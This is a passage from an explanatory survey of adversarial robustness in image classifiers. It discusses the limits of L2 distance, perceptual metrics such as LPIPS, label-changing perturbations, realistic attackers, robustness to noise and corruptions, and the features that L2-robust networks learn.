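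Pixel distance is therefore unreliable mainly when it is large. Two images far apart in L2 distance can look nearly identical, so a robustness score at a small radius leaves out many changes that people would hardly notice. A small enough L2 distance does guarantee that two images look alike. The usual ImageNet radius of 3 is close to the limit of that guarantee, below the macaw's two thresholds but above the one for the cat's eyes, though a person who notices a change around the eyes is still far from mistaking the cat for something else.

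One remedy is to replace the L2 distance with a measure closer to human vision. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares the internal activations. After rescaling, the activations from all the layers form one vector φ(x), and the distance between two images is ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂. In a study, LPIPS agreed well with participants' judgements of how visible seven kinds of adversarial perturbation were.

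They then trained a network against perturbations with a bounded LPIPS distance. It withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 perturbations, even though its training included none of the five. Their own LPIPS-bounded attack was much harder to resist and reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

The L2 norm is a crude measure of similarity, but no attacker can change how it works. A measure built from a neural network, however, can have adversarial examples of its own. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) uses pairs of images where people and the metrics agree on which image is closer to a reference. Adding an imperceptible perturbation often reverses a metric's ranking but not the human one.

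### When the true label changes

Robust accuracy relies on the assumption that the true label is the same everywhere in the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by reversing the usual attack. They looked for a small change to an image that would change the label people give it but not the classifier's answer.

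Their automatic method works on MNIST digits:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Rotate and shift training images of other digits slightly, and find the one closest to the test image.
3. Change the test image toward that digit as far as the limit allows.

Removing a few strokes might turn an 8 into a 3. The study used 100 such images for each of several perturbation limits, plus 50 test images edited by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of its labellers agreed on a new digit.

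With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing on 88%. Another group had published a network with a proof that at least 87% of the test set kept its original label within this limit. The proof was correct, but many of the predictions it guaranteed were wrong. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network gave 96% their original label, but its predictions matched the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, they matched on 12%.

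The human study did not include an L2 limit, but Tramèr and colleagues did test a network trained at an L2 radius of 2. They used images in which a small number of pixels had changed, typically about 25, and which people now labeled as a different digit. The network agreed with the new human labels on 27% of these images, compared with 80% for an undefended network. This suggests that L2 training made the network insensitive to changes that alter the digit, even beyond its training radius. The result doesn't refute any claim made for the network, because changing 25 pixels can produce an L2 distance of 5, and these images lay outside the ball used in training.

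Tramèr and colleagues give two examples with photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed it by 22. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier that correctly gave the same label throughout a ball of radius 22 around the hermit crab photograph, including to the noisy images, would also label the strawberry image a hermit crab.

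The usual radii are much smaller than this. Suppose an attacker repaints a square patch of a colour image, changing every value in it by 0.3. If the patch is k pixels wide, the L2 distance is 0.3·√(3k²), or about 0.52k. A radius of 3 therefore allows a patch almost six pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image, and a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a patch of about one pixel. Few objects are that small, so label changes probably have little effect on the standard L2 scores, though an ambiguous image near the border between two classes could be an exception.

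Scores at larger radii need more caution. Sen and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Sharif's group, which used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. People sometimes put two altered versions of an image in different categories, even though both were the same L2 distance from the original. At large radii, robustness curves and certified accuracy may therefore reward a classifier for ignoring real changes in content.

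A better distance measure would not remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different label. Given such a measure and one labelled example of each class, a computer could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example. Building an aligned measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

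They also found that even L-infinity training at small radii, below 0.1 on MNIST, made networks more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of digit. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training set reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that hardly any real attacker has to stay inside a norm ball. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing case. In the examples they collected, attackers had more freedom:

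- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a large border.
- A spammer designs an image from scratch around an advertisement, so there is no original to stay close to.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

An attacker may not need a perturbation. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker who submits ordinary images will need 20 attempts on average to get an error. Many defences lower clean accuracy, which makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases errors on ordinary images should be assumed to make a system less secure unless its designers can show otherwise.

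They illustrated the gap with the best MNIST defence of the time, a network by Madry's group trained against L-infinity perturbations. An attack that could change background pixels by any amount, but no other pixels, reduced its accuracy to 0%, although the digits remained easy to read. Drawing a line across the image at a random position and angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

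Norm balls were never meant to describe attackers. According to a 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used them as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would generalise. The critique says that the solutions found by then didn't seem to generalise.

L2 scores are still useful because robustness in a small ball is necessary for broader robustness, though not sufficient. Suppose an attacker can make any change that preserves an image's content, including every change in the ball. The classifier's accuracy against this attacker can't be higher than its robust accuracy in the ball, so a low L2 score is enough to show that it is unsafe. Laidlaw and colleagues found evidence for this relationship on ImageNet-100, where nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 attack was also vulnerable to their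 perceptual attack. Every point in the ball also has the original image's known label, so researchers can test a classifier without asking people to label new images, and can sometimes prove that it is robust in the ball.

The reply depends on the attacker being able to set pixel values exactly. An attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot reach most points in an L2 ball, and a system might resist stickers even if its L2 score is zero. The condition is realistic for attackers who upload image files.

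Whether L2 robustness is worth a loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. Goodfellow suggests comparing classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. ViT-L/2, the most robust CIFAR-10 network described earlier, has 97.0% clean accuracy and 86.1% robust accuracy at L2 radius 0.5. The best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is presumably close to zero. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the two are equally accurate when

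97.0(1 − q) + 86.1q = 99.5(1 − q),

which gives q = 2.8%. The robust network makes fewer mistakes if more than about one input in 35 comes from an attacker who stays within the ball. An attacker who can leave the ball would do more damage to the robust network than 86.1% suggests, and the break-even share would be higher.

### Noise and natural corruptions

L2 robustness is easier to justify if it also reduces ordinary errors. The geometry behind randomized smoothing gives a reason to expect fewer errors under random noise. For a linear classifier, an image's error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ determines its L2 distance to the decision boundary, which is −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. For example, if σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is 0.23 from the image.

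*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tests how well this formula describes real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then compared the distance the formula predicts with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. The two distances were close for most images. Adversarial training raised both the noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but it raised the distance more than the formula predicts.

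The agreement can be much worse for an individual image. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri" (a lemur), a class the noise test had missed.

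A theorem also shows that, for any classifier whose error rate μ under the noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. Current networks have far higher error rates. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ up to 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

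The link can also be used to test a new defence with little compute. Ford and colleagues tried several defences that had appeared to work because they masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. However, Madry's MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

Noise doesn't explain every adversarial example. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial image task with known true class boundaries. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to a true boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere, including on easy images. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and the remaining ones looked like ordinary mistakes on hard images. Training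 with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. These results fit Ford and colleagues' practical advice, but they also show that a low test error alone does not move adversarial examples farther from the original images.

Natural corruptions are more varied than noise. A standard benchmark applies 15 kinds, such as blur, fog and lower contrast, at five levels of severity. On the CIFAR-10 version, Ford and colleagues found that both adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise improved average accuracy across the corruptions. Adversarial training helped more with blur and noise training helped more with noise, but both made the network less accurate on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast level, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

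Noise training had a similar effect on an ImageNet network. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels of severity.

| ImageNet network | All corruptions tested | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.0% | 40.3% | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| Training on Gaussian noise | 52.6% | 43.4% | 54.0% | 39.0% |

The losses may occur partly because lower contrast brings all images closer together. At a tenth of the original contrast, two images that were 4 apart in L2 distance are 0.4 apart. A network that has learned to ignore changes of that size may ignore the difference between them.

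These tests again used Madry's adversarially trained network, which had L-infinity training, so the exact figures may not hold for an L2-trained one. But the argument about noise is specific to L2 distance and should apply at least as well to L2 training. An L2 score is reasonable evidence about robustness to fine-grained noise and some kinds of blur, but robustness to changes in weather, lighting and contrast needs to be tested directly.

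### What L2-robust networks learn

Researchers also use L2 attacks to study what networks learn from images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a small L2 perturbation that made an ordinary network predict some other class, and then changed the image's label to that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. A network trained on this set still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict an image's true class, although people don't notice them.

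On this account, an ordinary network is vulnerable partly because it makes good use of such fragile patterns. Adversarial training reduces its reliance on them, which would help explain why robust networks have tended to lose some clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a network relies on patterns that survive large perturbations but have little to do with the true label. On MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 because the dataset's digits are so uniform. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.4 barely disturbs this pattern, but counting bright pixels would be a poor way to recognise an 8 in general.

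Robust networks also seem to represent images in a way that is closer to human perception. Researchers have found pairs of images that look completely different to people but produce nearly the same internal activations in ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom's group in which such pairs were hard to find for robust networks. This is compatible with the results Tramèr and colleagues report on altered digits, because two images can have clearly different activations and still receive the same label.

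These features can be useful for other tasks. In 2020, Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks against L2 perturbations of various sizes and then reused them on a dozen other image datasets. On unaltered images from those datasets, the robust networks usually did better than ordinary networks with the same architecture, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. L2 training can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't expect an attack. The best training radius varied between datasets.
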